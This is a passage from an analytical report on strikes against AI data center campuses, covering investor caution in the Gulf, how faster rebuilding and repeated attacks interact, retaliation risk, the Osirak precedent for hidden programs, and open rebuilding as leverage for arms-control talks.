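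Customers and foreign investors have been more cautious than governments, which can order halls rebuilt but can't make foreign companies fill them with accelerators. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus but had signed no lease by September. An adviser to data center operators told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred, while international ones were split between carrying on and waiting.

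The Gulf is better evidence about plans for new sites than about rebuilding destroyed ones, because moving a mostly unbuilt campus is much easier than giving up a working grid connection.

### Repeated strikes, retaliation and talks

Repeated attacks caused the longest delays in the simulation of national losses. A single attack delays a country, but repeated attacks might prevent it from having large clusters for as long as they continued. Faster rebuilding makes that harder for the attacker. If an owner cuts the time on site from 24 months to 6, an attacker has to strike four times as often to leave the owner with the same chance of finishing.

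Each strike also renews the war, and the victim may retaliate against the attacker's own clusters, leaving the attacker to rebuild under the same threat. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world where states hold back AI by threatening sabotage. They also worry that this arrangement is stable only while states can see and disrupt one another's projects. Splitting up and burying clusters makes sense for each owner, but it would make the projects harder to see and disrupt.

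The history of nuclear programs suggests that a state may respond to an attack by hiding its work. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack increased Iraq's commitment to getting a bomb. A gigawatt AI campus is harder to hide than an enrichment program, but a rival that suspected secret clusters might strike sooner.

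Rebuilding in the open could instead give the two sides something to negotiate over. Satellites can track the work, and the halls take about 23 months to build and fit out before they provide any computing. A government could finish the buildings and power supply but hold off installing accelerators while it discussed limits on training. Installing them takes only 4 to 8 weeks, so its rival would have reason to doubt the offer and would probably want inspectors on site before agreeing not to attack the campus.
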